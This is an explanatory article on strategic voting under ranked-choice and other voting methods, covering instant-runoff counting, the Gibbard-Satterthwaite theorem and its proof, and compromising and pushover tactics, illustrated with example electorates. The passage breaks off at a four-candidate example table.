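# Optimal strategy on ranked-choice ballots

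## How ranked ballots are counted and what makes a vote strategic

On a ranked ballot, a voter lists the candidates in order of preference. Several voting methods use ranked ballots but count them differently. The most widespread in public elections is instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. It is also called the alternative vote or preferential voting.

A voter can rank the candidates in her true order, or in a different order because she expects that to produce a winner she likes better. Under every deterministic method (one in which the same ballots always give the same winner), a false order sometimes helps, unless one voter dictates the result or fewer than three candidates can win. Which false order helps, how often it helps and how much a voter would have to know to find it all depend on the counting rule.

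### The instant-runoff count

Election officials count each ballot for its first choice. A candidate with more than half of the ballots wins. Otherwise, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to its next choice still in the race. They repeat this until one candidate holds more than half of the ballots that still list a remaining candidate.

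Take three candidates, A, B and C, and 100 voters, and call these voters the first example electorate:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | A-B-C |
| 10 | B-A-C |
| 15 | B-C-A |
| 40 | C-B-A |

In an election with 100 ballots, A has 35 first-place votes, B has 25 and C has 40. Nobody has the 51 needed for a majority, so B, who has the fewest, is eliminated. Ten of B's ballots rank A next and fifteen rank C next, so C wins with 55 votes to A's 45.

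Seventy-five voters put B second, but those second places were never counted, because A and C both stayed in until the final round. B finished last even though 65 of the 100 voters prefer B to A and 60 prefer B to C. This makes B the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate in one-to-one majority contests. Green-Armytage shows the same pattern in *Voting methods* with candidates called Left, Center and Right, where nearly everybody finds Center acceptable but too few rank Center first.

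The second example electorate also has 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 41 | A-B-C |
| 39 | B-A-C |
| 12 | C-A-B |
| 8 | C-B-A |

This time C is eliminated, with 20 first-place votes to A's 41 and B's 39. Twelve of C's ballots go to A and eight to B, so A wins 53 to 47. A would also beat C head-to-head, 80 to 20, which makes A the Condorcet winner. The contest is really between A and B, since 80 voters rank C last.

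Real ballots are messier, mostly because many voters stop ranking early. On 3 November 2026, Multnomah County, Oregon, used ranked-choice voting for the first time to choose the chair of its commission. Sumpter (2026), in *A big night for ranked choice voting*, reports the count as of midnight. Shannon Singleton had 101,878 first-place votes, Julia Brim-Edwards 69,424 and Sharon Meieran 44,860, with 591 write-ins. Singleton's 47% fell short of a majority. After Meieran and the write-ins were eliminated, 13,976 of their ballots went to Singleton and 20,706 to Brim-Edwards, and Singleton led the final round by 115,854 to 90,130. The other 10,769 ballots ranked neither finalist. Officials call such ballots exhausted and leave them out when calculating the winner's majority.

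More candidates mean more rounds, and the order in which candidates are eliminated can then matter a good deal. New York City's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor took eight rounds. In the official table, which *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) reproduces, Maya Wiley was second for six rounds. Then Andrew Yang was eliminated, and after his ballots were transferred, Kathryn Garcia led Wiley by 12,204 votes. Wiley was eliminated next, so the count never matched her head-to-head against Eric Adams, who beat Garcia by 404,513 to 397,316.

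Throughout the count, a ballot counts for one candidate at a time and moves to a lower choice only when every candidate ranked above it is out of the count. In *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, Lieberman and Jones (2026) conclude that under the single transferable vote, a multi-winner method that is the same as IRV when there is only one seat, the choices a voter ranks below a candidate can neither help nor harm that candidate, because the ballot moves down only after the candidate has been elected or eliminated.

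### Where voters use it, and what its advocates promise

Australia has elected members of parliament this way since 1918, and Ireland chooses its president by the same count (Dellis and Kröger 2024, *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*). Several Canadian parties use it to pick their leaders, and the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences uses it to pick the Best Picture. By March 2026, 49 U.S. jurisdictions had used ranked-choice voting or approved it for coming elections, according to *Where is ranked choice voting used?* by FairVote, the main American group campaigning for the method. Maine and Alaska use it statewide, and some of the 49 use the multi-winner form.

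On 3 November 2026, voters in Longmont, Colorado, adopted ranked-choice voting, while voters in Honolulu rejected it. In Alaska, a second attempt in two years to repeal it failed by an unofficial count of 53.52% to 46.48% (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

Supporters of ranked-choice voting present honest voting as one of its main benefits. FairVote says in *Ranked Choice Voting* that "Voters can simply rank candidates in order of preference" and that this "frees voters from worrying about how others will vote". Britain's Electoral Reform Society has promised "no more tactical voting", a claim that Dellis and Kröger quote and test. Dillon Rankin, a co-founder of the campaign in Longmont, praised the method because it lets people "rank your candidates honestly, as opposed to strategically" (Buskey, 2026, *Longmont, CO votes to adopt ranked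 choice voting*).

FairVote's *Ranked choice voting FAQ* correctly says that naming a second choice cannot hurt a voter's first, for the reason Lieberman and Jones prove. But it does not follow that a voter can ignore how everyone else will vote. The candidates ranked below someone on a ballot cannot hurt him, but those ranked above him can. A voter who puts her favourite first withholds her first place from her second choice, who may need it to survive the early rounds. In the first example electorate, B was eliminated because he had too few first places, although every voter ranked him first or second.

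### Sincere and optimal ballots

A sincere ballot ranks the candidates in the voter's true order of preference. An optimal ballot has the highest expected benefit for the voter, given her beliefs about the other ballots. Dellis and Kröger call a vote strategic when it is optimal, so a strategic vote may also be sincere.

Expected benefit has an exact meaning. Let *u* be the value the voter puts on each candidate's winning, let *s* stand for one possible set of ballots from everybody else, and let *p(s)* be the probability she gives it. If she submits the ranking *r*, some candidate *W(r, s)* wins. The expected benefit of *r* is then

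E(*r*) = Σ *p(s)* × *u*(*W(r, s)*),

with the sum running over every possible *s*. The optimal ballot is the ranking with the largest total. With three candidates there are six full rankings to compare, with four there are 24, and with ten there are more than three and a half million.

Most terms in the sum don't affect which ranking is best, because the same candidate wins whatever the voter writes. One ranking can be better than another only in cases where her ballot is pivotal, meaning that it changes who wins. Suppose a 101st voter joins the first example electorate and knows all the other ballots. Whichever of the six orders she submits, B is still eliminated first and C still beats A. All six are therefore optimal, including her sincere one.

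Two voters with the same ranking and the same beliefs about the odds can have different best ballots, because how strongly they prefer each candidate also matters. Suppose both prefer A to B and B to C, and are considering submitting B-A-C instead. Both believe the switch would turn a win for C into a win for B with probability 0.002, turn a win for A into a win for B with probability 0.001, and otherwise change nothing. The first voter values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0. Switching gains her 0.002 × 9 and loses her 0.001 × 1, a net gain of 0.017, so she should switch. The second values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0. Switching gains her 0.002 × 1 and loses her 0.001 × 9, a net loss of 0.007, so she should keep her true order.

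A ballot does not show whether the voter ranked the candidates sincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists six possible orders for three candidates, and any of them could be a voter's honest ranking. If ten of the 40 people who submitted C-B-A in the first example electorate really prefer B, the officials still have piles of 35, 10, 15 and 40, and the rule still has to give the same winner. Any rule that discounted those ten ballots would also discount the 30 sincere ones. Incomplete ballots are ambiguous too, because a voter may leave a candidate off as a tactic or because she has never heard of him. Lieberman and Jones therefore let an honest ballot be incomplete. Researchers who want to know who voted sincerely have to learn the true preferences some other way, such as by surveying voters or, as Dellis and Kröger did, by assigning preferences to paid participants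 in a laboratory.

### Four kinds of insincere ballot

*Compromising* is ranking a stronger but less-liked candidate above one's favourite to stop someone worse. *Pushover voting* is ranking a weak candidate higher so that one's preferred candidate faces an easier opponent in the final round. Green-Armytage classes it as a "paradoxical" strategy because a voter can help her favourite by moving him down the ballot. *Burying* is ranking a strong rival below candidates one likes less, to lower the rival's standing. *Truncation* is leaving some candidates unranked. It is strategic when the voter has an opinion about them but withholds it because ranking them, even low on the ballot, might help them against someone she prefers.

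Compromising and pushover voting usually change the top of the ballot. Burying and truncation may involve only the lower rankings, so their effect depends largely on how the counting rule uses those rankings.

### The methods that serve as comparisons

Under *plurality*, the system used in most American and British elections, each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. A *two-round runoff* begins the same way, but if nobody has a majority, the top two candidates meet in a second election. With three candidates, it elects the same winner as IRV if everyone votes sincerely and opinions don't change between rounds. With more candidates, the winners can differ because IRV eliminates candidates one at a time.

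The *Borda count* gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. With *n* candidates, first place is worth *n* − 1 points, second place *n* − 2, and so on down to zero for last place. The candidate with the highest total wins. The method's inventor, Jean-Charles de Borda, knew that voters could exploit it. Dellis and Kröger repeat an anecdote in which Pierre-Simon Laplace raised the problem and Borda answered that he meant his method only for honest men.

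*Minimax* represents the Condorcet methods here, which always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. It compares the candidates in pairs and elects the one whose worst defeat is the smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so they win automatically. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. In an example of Green-Armytage's, 35 voters rank A-B-C, 33 rank B-C-A and 32 rank C-A-B. A beats B 67 to 33, B beats C 68 to 32, and C beats A 65 to 35. Each candidate loses once, and minimax elects A because A's loss is the narrowest.

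If everyone votes sincerely, the two example electorates come out as follows:

| Method | First example electorate | Second example electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | C (40 votes; A 35, B 25) | A (41 votes; B 39, C 20) |
| Two-round runoff | C (55-45 over A) | A (53-47 over B) |
| IRV | C (55-45 over A) | A (53-47 over B) |
| Borda | B (125 points; C 95, A 80) | A (133 points; B 127, C 40) |
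| Minimax | B (beats A 65-35, C 60-40) | A (beats B 53-47, C 80-20) |

Two other methods don't use rankings. In *approval voting*, a voter marks as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most marks wins. In *score voting*, she rates each candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Sincerity is less strictly defined under these methods, since a voter who prefers A to B and B to C can approve A alone or both A and B without misrepresenting her preferences. In the first example electorate, C wins with 40 approvals if every voter approves only her favourite. If every voter approves her top two, B wins with 100 approvals, against 55 for C and 45 for A.

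## Why every deterministic voting method sometimes rewards an insincere ballot

In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that every voting procedure probably rewards insincere voting in some cases. Vlek (2009) notes in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of university slides, that they could prove something like this only for one family of procedures. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the general proof in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) by proving a broader result that also covers procedures without rankings.

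### Gibbard's theorem and its version for ranked ballots

The broader result concerns what Gibbard called game forms. In a game form, each person chooses one of the actions available to her, and the chosen actions together determine a single outcome, with no chance involved. An election is a game form in which the actions are ballots. A vote in several rounds is also a game form, if an action is a complete plan for what to do in each round.

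A ballot is *dominant* for a voter if it gets her a result at least as good as any other ballot would, however the others vote. A procedure is *straightforward* if every voter has a dominant ballot, whatever her preferences. A *dictator* is a voter who can bring about any possible outcome by her choice of ballot, however the others vote. Gibbard proved that every straightforward procedure with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

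Therefore, under any deterministic voting method with three or more possible winners and no dictator, some voter with some set of preferences has no ballot that is best regardless of how the others vote. To choose well, that voter must know or guess what the other ballots will be.

For ranked ballots, the result can be stated more precisely, because a ranking can be true or false. A voter *manipulates* a method if she submits a false ranking and gets a winner she prefers to the one her true ranking would have produced. If nobody could ever manipulate a method, each voter's true ranking would be a dominant ballot, so the method would be straightforward, and if at least three candidates could win, it would have a dictator. So every deterministic ranked method with at least three possible winners either has a dictator or is open to manipulation. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently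 reached the same conclusion in a 1975 article, so it is usually called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

Approval and score voting don't use rankings, so only the broader theorem covers them. Suppose a voter in an approval election prefers B to C and C to A, there are 100 other voters, and officials break ties alphabetically. If the others give A 50 approvals, C 50 and B 20, she should approve both B and C, which elects C. Approving B alone would let A win on the tie-break. If the others give C 50, B 49 and A 20, she should approve only B, which ties B with C and elects B. Approving C as well would elect C.

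No ballot is best in both cases, because she needs to approve C in one and not in the other. Both ballots are sincere, but she still has to guess how the others will vote. Under score voting she has the same problem, except that she must decide how many points to give C instead of whether to approve C.

### Why a method nobody can manipulate must have a dictator

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny 2001) gives a short proof of the ranked version. The proof assumes a deterministic method in which voters may submit any ranking, each of at least three candidates can win, and no voter ever gains by submitting a false ranking, and it shows that one voter must then be a dictator.

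Reny first derives a property called *monotonicity*, which means that if A wins and some voters then change their ballots without moving A below anyone he had been above, A still wins. To see why it holds, suppose one voter makes such a change and the winner becomes B. Her old ranking must have had A above B, or a voter whose true ranking was the old one would have gained by submitting the new one. Her new ranking also has A above B, because A hasn't dropped. But then a voter whose *true* ranking is the new one gets B by being honest and could get A, whom she prefers, by submitting the old one. This contradicts the assumption that a false ranking never helps. If several voters change their ballots, the argument applies to them one at a time.

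It follows that a candidate whom everyone ranks first must win. Every candidate can win, so for any candidate A, some set of ballots elects A. If those voters all move A to the top of their ballots, A still wins, and A keeps winning however they reorder the candidates below.

Now suppose every voter submits A-C-B, so that A wins. We go through the voters in a fixed order, and on each ballot we move B up one place at a time until he is first. Once B is first on every ballot he must win, so the winner has to change at some point. The winner can change only when B passes A on someone's ballot, because no other move lowers A. The new winner must be B. If it were C, undoing the swap of A and B would leave C where he was relative to both, so C would have won before the swap too. The voter on whose ballot the change happens is called the pivotal voter. Rows 1 and 2 below show the ballots just before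 and just after B passes A on hers.

| Row | Voters before her | Pivotal voter | Voters after her | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B-A-C | A-B-C | A-C-B | A |
| 2 | B-A-C | B-A-C | A-C-B | B |
| 3 | B-C-A | B-A-C | C-A-B | B |
| 4 | B-C-A | A-B-C | C-A-B | A |
| 5 | C-B-A | A-C-B | C-A-B | A |
| 6 | C-B-A | A-C-B | C-B-A | A |

In row 3 the other voters all lower A, but B stays first on the earlier ballots and last on the later ones. B has not fallen relative to any other candidate on any ballot, so B still wins.

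In row 4 the pivotal voter puts A back above B. C hasn't moved relative to anyone, so C can't be the new winner. On every ballot, B is above and below the same candidates as in row 1, where he lost, so he can't win either and the winner must be A.

Between rows 4 and 5, B and C trade places on some ballots, but no ballot changes how it ranks A against either of them, so A wins again. In row 6 the later voters move B above A. As before, C can't take over. B can't win either, because every ballot now ranks C above B. If B won, the voters could all move C to the top without lowering B below anyone he had been above, and B would still win with C ranked first on every ballot. So A also wins in row 6.

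In row 6, A wins even though every voter except the pivotal one ranks him last. As long as she ranks A first, changing the ballots can't lower him on any of them, because he is already last on everyone else's. A therefore wins whenever she ranks him first. Repeating the procedure finds such a voter for B and for C, and all three must be the same person. If any two were different people, each could rank their own candidate first, and the election would have two winners.

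The proof needs a third candidate for rows 5 and 6, where C stops B from winning. With only two candidates, the sweep still finds a pivotal voter (under majority rule, the one who completes B's majority), but that voter need not be a dictator. Each row has a single winner because the method is deterministic. Voters must be free to submit any ranking because the six rows use all six possible orders of three candidates. With more than three candidates, the extra ones can be ranked where they don't affect these comparisons.

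Gibbard's broader theorem follows from the ranked one. Suppose some procedure, such as approval voting, were straightforward, meaning that each voter had a dominant ballot whatever her ranking. Let each voter give her ranking to a clerk, who fills in her dominant ballot. The result is a ranked method in which no voter gains by giving a false ranking. Every outcome that was possible before is still possible. If some set of ballots elects X, imagine that all the voters like X best. The clerk can replace those ballots one by one with the voters' dominant ballots, and X still wins because each replacement does at least as well for its voter. By the ranked theorem, the clerk's method therefore has a dictator, and a similar replacement argument shows that she could also dictate the outcome of the original procedure.

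Gibbard's proof used an older result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had shown that when there are three or more options, any rule that turns voters' rankings into a group ranking and meets a few mild conditions must have a dictator. Gibbard used the voting method to build a group ranking, comparing X with Y by moving both to the top of every ballot and seeing which one won. Reny prints proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in parallel columns, and they match almost line by line. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, had a computer check Arrow's theorem and derived the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from it, so there is little doubt that it is true. A voting method can avoid its conclusion only by violating one of its assumptions.

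### Two candidates, or candidates on a line

If only two candidates can win, majority voting gives everyone a dominant ballot. A vote for the candidate she prefers can only help him.

Someone has to choose the two candidates. If voters do it, in a primary or in the first round of a two-round runoff, the whole procedure again has three or more possible winners. Gibbard's theorem then applies, and in the earlier round voters again have to guess how others will vote. If a party committee or a signature rule chooses the two, voters don't have to guess because they have no say in the choice.

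Another way to avoid this problem is to restrict the preferences voters can have. Suppose the candidates are arranged on a line from left to right, and each voter has a favorite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call these preferences *single-peaked*. Duncan Black proposed in 1948 that preferences on many political questions have this form. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, reports that Black showed two things for an odd number of voters. The option at the median peak beats every other option in one-to-one majority votes, and no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences.

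Suppose five people must set a budget, and their ideal figures are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 million. If they choose the median, the budget is 5 million. The person who wants 7 million can't raise it by misreporting, because the median stays at 5 if she reports 9 or 90 and falls if she reports less than 5. If the group used the average instead, honest reports would give 5.2 million, but she could raise it to 7 by reporting 16.

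*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies every rule of this kind. If a rule depends only on the voters' peaks, treats voters alike, never picks an option when everyone prefers another, and cannot be manipulated, then it takes the median of the voters' peaks and a set of fixed extra ballots, one fewer than the number of voters. With five voters there are four extra ballots. If two are at the bottom of the scale and two at the top, they cancel out, which gives Black's rule. If all four are at 4 million, the budget stays at 4 million unless all five people want more or all five want less.

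The first example electorate is single-peaked with B in the middle, because there are only three candidates and nobody ranks B last. The 50th and 51st voters on the line both favor B, so the median rule elects B. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects C from the same ballots, which gives A's supporters, who like C least, a reason to consider ranking B first. Single-peaked preferences alone don't remove this incentive. The counting rule also has to use the line, as the median rule does and IRV doesn't.

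Penn, Patty and Gailmard showed in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness* (2011) that a voting rule must be dictatorial if neither individuals nor groups can manipulate it by misrepresenting their preferences. They assumed that voters' preferences are single-peaked along some line, but that the rule doesn't specify which line.

So election officials would have to publish an official left-to-right order of the candidates before anyone voted, and the candidates would no doubt fight over it. Voters' rankings would also have to fit that order. In the second example electorate, each candidate is last on somebody's ballot, so no order fits every ballot. Putting A in the middle comes closest, but that still doesn't fit the eight voters who rank C first and A last. Moulin also warned that the idea of a single peak doesn't carry over directly to two dimensions, as when voters care about both taxes and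 immigration.

### Leaving it to chance

A voting method can easily make honesty the best strategy if it may use chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes two ways to do this. One is the *random ballot*, in which officials draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate ranked first on it. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, so she should rank her real favorite first. The other is to draw two candidates at random and elect whichever one a majority of ballots ranks higher. A false ranking can then change the result only by electing the candidate she likes less of the two.

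In the first example electorate, the random ballot elects A 35% of the time, B 25% and C 40%. The random pair elects B whenever B is drawn, which happens two times in three, and C otherwise. In the second example electorate, the random ballot elects C 20% of the time, even though 80 of the 100 voters rank C last.

Gibbard called these schemes unattractive, but his 1977 theorem shows that no much better ones exist. If no voter can raise her expected benefit by submitting a false ranking, the scheme must be a lottery over rules in which only one voter's ballot has any effect and rules in which only two fixed candidates can win. Suppose a candidate must also have no chance of winning when everyone prefers the same rival. The random pair fails this test because it can draw two candidates whom everyone ranks below a third. With three or more candidates, only lotteries over dictators, such as the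 random ballot, meet both requirements.

Even random methods that never reward an insincere ballot can pass over good compromises. Suppose one voter values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, and another values C at 10, B at 9 and A at 0. The random ballot gives each voter an even chance of 10 or 0, for an expected value of 5, and never elects B, whom both value at 9. Gibbard proved that if we also require that no other lottery be better for everybody, the only such method left is an ordinary dictatorship.

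The 1977 result covers ballots that rank every candidate without ties. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended it to other kinds of ballot, so adding a lottery to approval or score voting does not avoid it either.

### Letting several candidates win

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that the method always names exactly one winner, but real methods sometimes produce ties. In *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, Duggan and Schwartz (2000) noted that a reasonable method might escape manipulation by allowing a few ties, and investigated whether any does.

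It is hard to say when a voter prefers one set of tied winners to another. A voter who likes A best and C least might or might not prefer a tie between A and C to B alone, depending on how she thinks the tie will be broken, and voters may disagree about that. The US presidential election of 1824 produced no winner and went to the House of Representatives, and Duggan and Schwartz remark that the outcome surprised some voters more than others. They therefore count a false ranking as manipulation only if it could benefit the voter whatever she believes about the tie-break. In practice, this means that it improves either the best or the worst of the tied winners.

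Even so, they proved that with three or more candidates, a method can't meet four conditions at once: nobody can manipulate it in this sense; every candidate is among the winners for some set of ballots; no voter always gets her favorite as the sole winner; and there is no tie when all the voters submit the same ranking, or when all but one do and that one only swaps the top two. *Strategic Manipulation* (Endriss, 2010) gives a simpler version. If every candidate can be the sole winner, and neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate the method, then there is a voter whose favorite is always among the winners.

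One rule that treats all voters alike and resists both optimists and pessimists elects every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first. An optimist's favorite is already among the winners, and a pessimist can't remove anybody else's favorite, so neither gains by lying. In the first example electorate, this rule elects A, B and C, and a tie-break must still choose among them. The 1973 theorem covers the complete procedure if the tie-break is deterministic, and the 1977 theorem covers it if the tie-break is a lottery.

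### Is strategic voting a bad thing?

*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences, without implying wrongdoing. Most writers on the subject have still assumed that there should be less of it. The political theorists Dowding and van Hees (2006) disagree, and their *In Praise of Manipulation* challenges two complaints about it.

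The first complaint is that manipulation is dishonest. Dowding and van Hees use the example of the 2000 US presidential election, in which some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep out George W. Bush. Such a voter doesn't report her true first choice, but she votes for Gore because she wants him to win, given who can win. They call this sincere manipulation and compare her to a shopper who buys beer because she can't afford champagne, whom nobody would call a liar.

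Insincere manipulation here means supporting one candidate in order to elect another. For example, a committee of four might keep the status quo, X, unless another option has more first places than any rival. Two members put Z first, one puts Y first, and one ranks X first, Y second and Z last. If everyone votes honestly, Z wins. If the member who likes X best puts Y first instead, Y and Z tie, so X stays in place.

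Dowding and van Hees prove that a voting rule leaves no need for this second kind of manipulation if and only if a winning candidate still wins when voters move him to the top of their ballots. Plurality voting has this property, so whenever a group can gain by voting strategically under plurality, it can gain by voting for the candidate it actually wants to elect. IRV lacks the property because pushover voting can work under it. A group may get its favorite elected by ranking a weak candidate first, and lose the election if it moves its favorite back to the top. Someone who objects only to this kind of insincerity therefore has a reason to prefer plurality to IRV.

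The other complaint, from Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis, is about fairness and openness. Strategic voting rewards more skilled voters, wastes effort on finding out what others want, gives voters a motive to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records hard to read, and makes results less predictable. Dowding and van Hees answer that most of these are problems of unequal information, not of voting rules. A voter who might gain from strategy has a reason to learn how the count works and what her fellow citizens think, which they consider good for democracy. Deception also happens where nobody can gain from a false ballot. In a two-candidate race, Bush's supporters could pretend to favor Gore so that Gore's real supporters felt safe staying at home.

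They also consider the charge that Nader's supporters have an unfair advantage because they can fall back on Gore, while Gore's and Bush's supporters have no useful alternative. They reply that equality in voting means one person, one vote, not one vote for one's top choice, so a Nader supporter who votes for Gore has still cast a single vote.

That seems right, since everyone has the same ballots to choose from and which of them are useful depends on where the other voters stand, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about skill. Blaming unequal information doesn't resolve the complaint, because a method under which the best ballot is hard to find gives more of an edge to those who can find it. Telling people that they now have a reason to study helps those with the time to do it. Dowding and van Hees suggest that a less predictable election gives voters a stronger reason to learn about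 each other, but this isn't obvious, since voters may decide that the effort is hopeless. They concede that manipulation may cause a great deal of inequality, inefficiency or randomness in some cases. How much it causes under a given method depends on how often a false ranking helps the voter who casts it and how much a voter must know to use one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that for each method there is at least one set of ballots at which at least one voter could gain by lying. With three candidates and 100 voters, there are 6^100 possible sets of ballots, a number with 78 digits. The theorem does not distinguish a method that rewards a false ranking in just one of them from a method that rewards one in half of them. Researchers have to measure that difference with simulated elections and real ballots.

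The theorem also leaves open how much a voter gains by manipulating. She may only slightly prefer the new winner to the one her sincere ballot would have elected, and the theorem doesn't cover how the change affects other voters.

The theorem also describes what a voter could achieve if the other ballots were fixed and she knew them all. A real voter has to choose under uncertainty, and her sincere ballot may still be optimal, even under a method open to manipulation. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity among the reasons why people may not manipulate, and quotes a remark that this ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". Computer scientists have asked whether working out the best ranking might be too hard even for someone who knows every other ballot, but most voters are limited first by what they don't know. To benefit from a false ranking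 under IRV, a voter needs some idea of which candidates will survive each round and by how much.

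## How one ranking changes an instant-runoff result

In the first example electorate, B is eliminated first, even though a majority prefers B to either A or C, and C then beats A in the final round. A voter who dislikes that result can change only her own vote. Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), that vote counts for one surviving candidate at a time, so her lower rankings can't hurt the candidates she ranks higher.

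Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, calls this property *later-no-harm*. IRV also has *later-no-help*, which means that lower choices can't help a higher one either. Supporters of IRV value both properties highly, but the philosopher Michael Dummett thought the guarantee "quite unreasonable", according to Woodall's earlier article, *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (1994).

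Ranking one candidate high can hurt those ranked lower, so strategy under instant-runoff voting means choosing which candidate the ballot should count for in each round.

### The rankings worth considering

The last two places on a complete ballot count only after every candidate ranked above them has been eliminated. By then the candidates in those places are the only two left, so their order is a vote in a two-candidate final, and the voter should rank the one she prefers higher.

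If two rankings differ only in the order of the last two candidates, one of them gives the voter at least as good a result as the other, however everyone else votes. With *m* candidates there are *m*! complete rankings, so *m*!/2 are worth considering. That is three rankings for three candidates, 12 for four and 60 for five.

In a three-way race, a voter whose true order is A-B-C needs to consider only the ballots A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B. She gains nothing by burying B beneath C on an A-C-B ballot.

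Several of the remaining rankings may be equally good. Dellis and Kröger gave participants in their experiment the true preference order A-B-C and three computerized voters, who in one election submitted B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A. If the participant votes sincerely, A and B tie for last with one first place each, and a random draw eliminates one of them. If A is eliminated, B ties with C in the final round, and if B is eliminated, C wins. B therefore wins a quarter of the time. Ranking B first raises B's chance to a half, whether A or C comes second, because the ballot is never transferred from B. In a similar election with four candidates, all six rankings that began with B were optimal.

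### Every way one ballot can matter among three candidates

A single ballot can change an instant-runoff result only if two candidates are tied or one vote apart at some point in the count. With three candidates, this can happen in the final round, between the two survivors, or in the first round, between two candidates trying to avoid last place. A close contest for last place matters only if at least one of the two would beat the third candidate in the final round, because otherwise the third candidate wins regardless of which one is eliminated.

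This leaves 12 pivotal events, three in the final round and nine in the first. The table lists them for a voter whose true order is A-B-C. It omits three-way ties and cases where both rounds are close at once.

| Close call | Head-to-head results | Winner is either | Best ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final: A against B | | A or B | A-B-C or C-A-B |
| Final: A against C | | A or C | A-B-C or B-A-C |
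| Final: B against C | | B or C | A-B-C or B-A-C |
| A and B for last | A and B both beat C | A or B | A-B-C |
| A and B for last | A beats C, C beats B | A or C | A-B-C |
| A and B for last | B beats C, C beats A | B or C | B-A-C |
| A and C for last | A and C both beat B | A or C | A-B-C |
| A and C for last | A beats B, B beats C | A or B | A-B-C |
| A and C for last | C beats B, B beats A | B or C | A-B-C |
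| B and C for last | B and C both beat A | B or C | B-A-C |
| B and C for last | C beats A, A beats B | A or C | B-A-C |
| B and C for last | B beats A, A beats C | A or B | C-A-B |

The sincere ballot is always best in a close final. It is also best whenever A and C are competing to avoid last place, even if A can't win, because keeping A in the race then means B wins the final instead of C.

For a voter who prefers A to B and B to C, the ballot B-A-C is best in three cases. In the first, A and B are nearly tied for last place, and B would beat C in the final but A wouldn't. *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, a JOP Blog post by the political scientists Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki, describes an example in which A and B are equally likely to reach the final, but only B, perhaps a centrist, has a chance of beating C there. In the second,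 B and C are nearly tied for last place and either would beat A, so ranking B first helps to eliminate C. In the third, A would beat B in the final but lose to C, so the voter ranks B first to help make B the opponent.

The ballot C-A-B is best in only one case, when B would beat A, A would beat C, and B and C are nearly tied for last place. Ranking C first then helps eliminate B, leaving A to face C in the final round. The same ballot does harm in seven of the other 11 cases.

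The best ballot can't be chosen by counting rows, because some of these events are much more likely than others in any given election and the voter's values also matter. The two voters in the opening section agreed on the odds but had different best ballots. They were weighing the rows in which B-A-C saves B from losing to C against the rows in which it makes A lose when A would otherwise win.

How often each row applies depends heavily on the number of voters. Dellis and Kröger examined all 216 sets of ballots that three voters can submit over three candidates, and a fourth voter's ballot was decisive under both IRV and the Borda count in 80.6% of them. In the first example electorate, a 101st voter does not change the result.

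### Compromising: six voters elect B

The 35 voters who rank A-B-C in the first electorate get C, their last choice. A loses the final round to C 45 to 55, though B would beat C 60 to 40 head to head. If six of those 35 voters submit B-A-C instead, the first count becomes A 29, B 31, C 40. A is eliminated, A's 29 ballots transfer to B, and B wins 60 to 40.

The first four switches don't change the result. The fifth ties A and B at 30 votes, which gives B an even chance of surviving in A's place and then winning. The sixth puts B ahead, so B survives and wins. Each switch takes one vote from A and gives it to B, which narrows A's lead by two, so six voters can overturn a lead of ten.

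The other 29 A-voters don't need to change their sincere rankings. Their ballots transfer to B when A is eliminated and supply 29 of B's 60 votes in the final round.

Exaggerating their preference for A over C would not have helped A's supporters. Laslier (2015) proves in *Heuristic voting under the Alternative Vote* that this tactic never works under IRV with three candidates. Suppose that voters who prefer one finalist to the other move their preferred finalist to the top of their ballots and the other to the bottom. Neither finalist loses any first places and the third candidate can't gain any, so the third candidate is still eliminated. The same two candidates meet in the final round, with every voter on the same side as before. In the first electorate, the ten B-A-C voters could all move A to the top, and C would still beat A 55 to 45.

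Under Laslier's alternative, voters replace the losing finalist with someone who can win, as the six A-voters do. He thinks many people would do this without calculation because supporters tend to cool towards a candidate who is about to lose, which he calls "sour grapes" behavior. This psychological claim is only a conjecture in his paper, but lowering a favorite has the same effect on the count whether voters do it on purpose or out of disappointment.

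With four candidates, exaggeration can occasionally succeed, and Laslier constructs an example with 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 26 | A-C-B-D |
| 25 | B-C-D-A |
| 15 | C-D-A-B |
| 10 | C-D-B-A |
| 23 | D-A-C-B |
| 1 | D-B-A-C |

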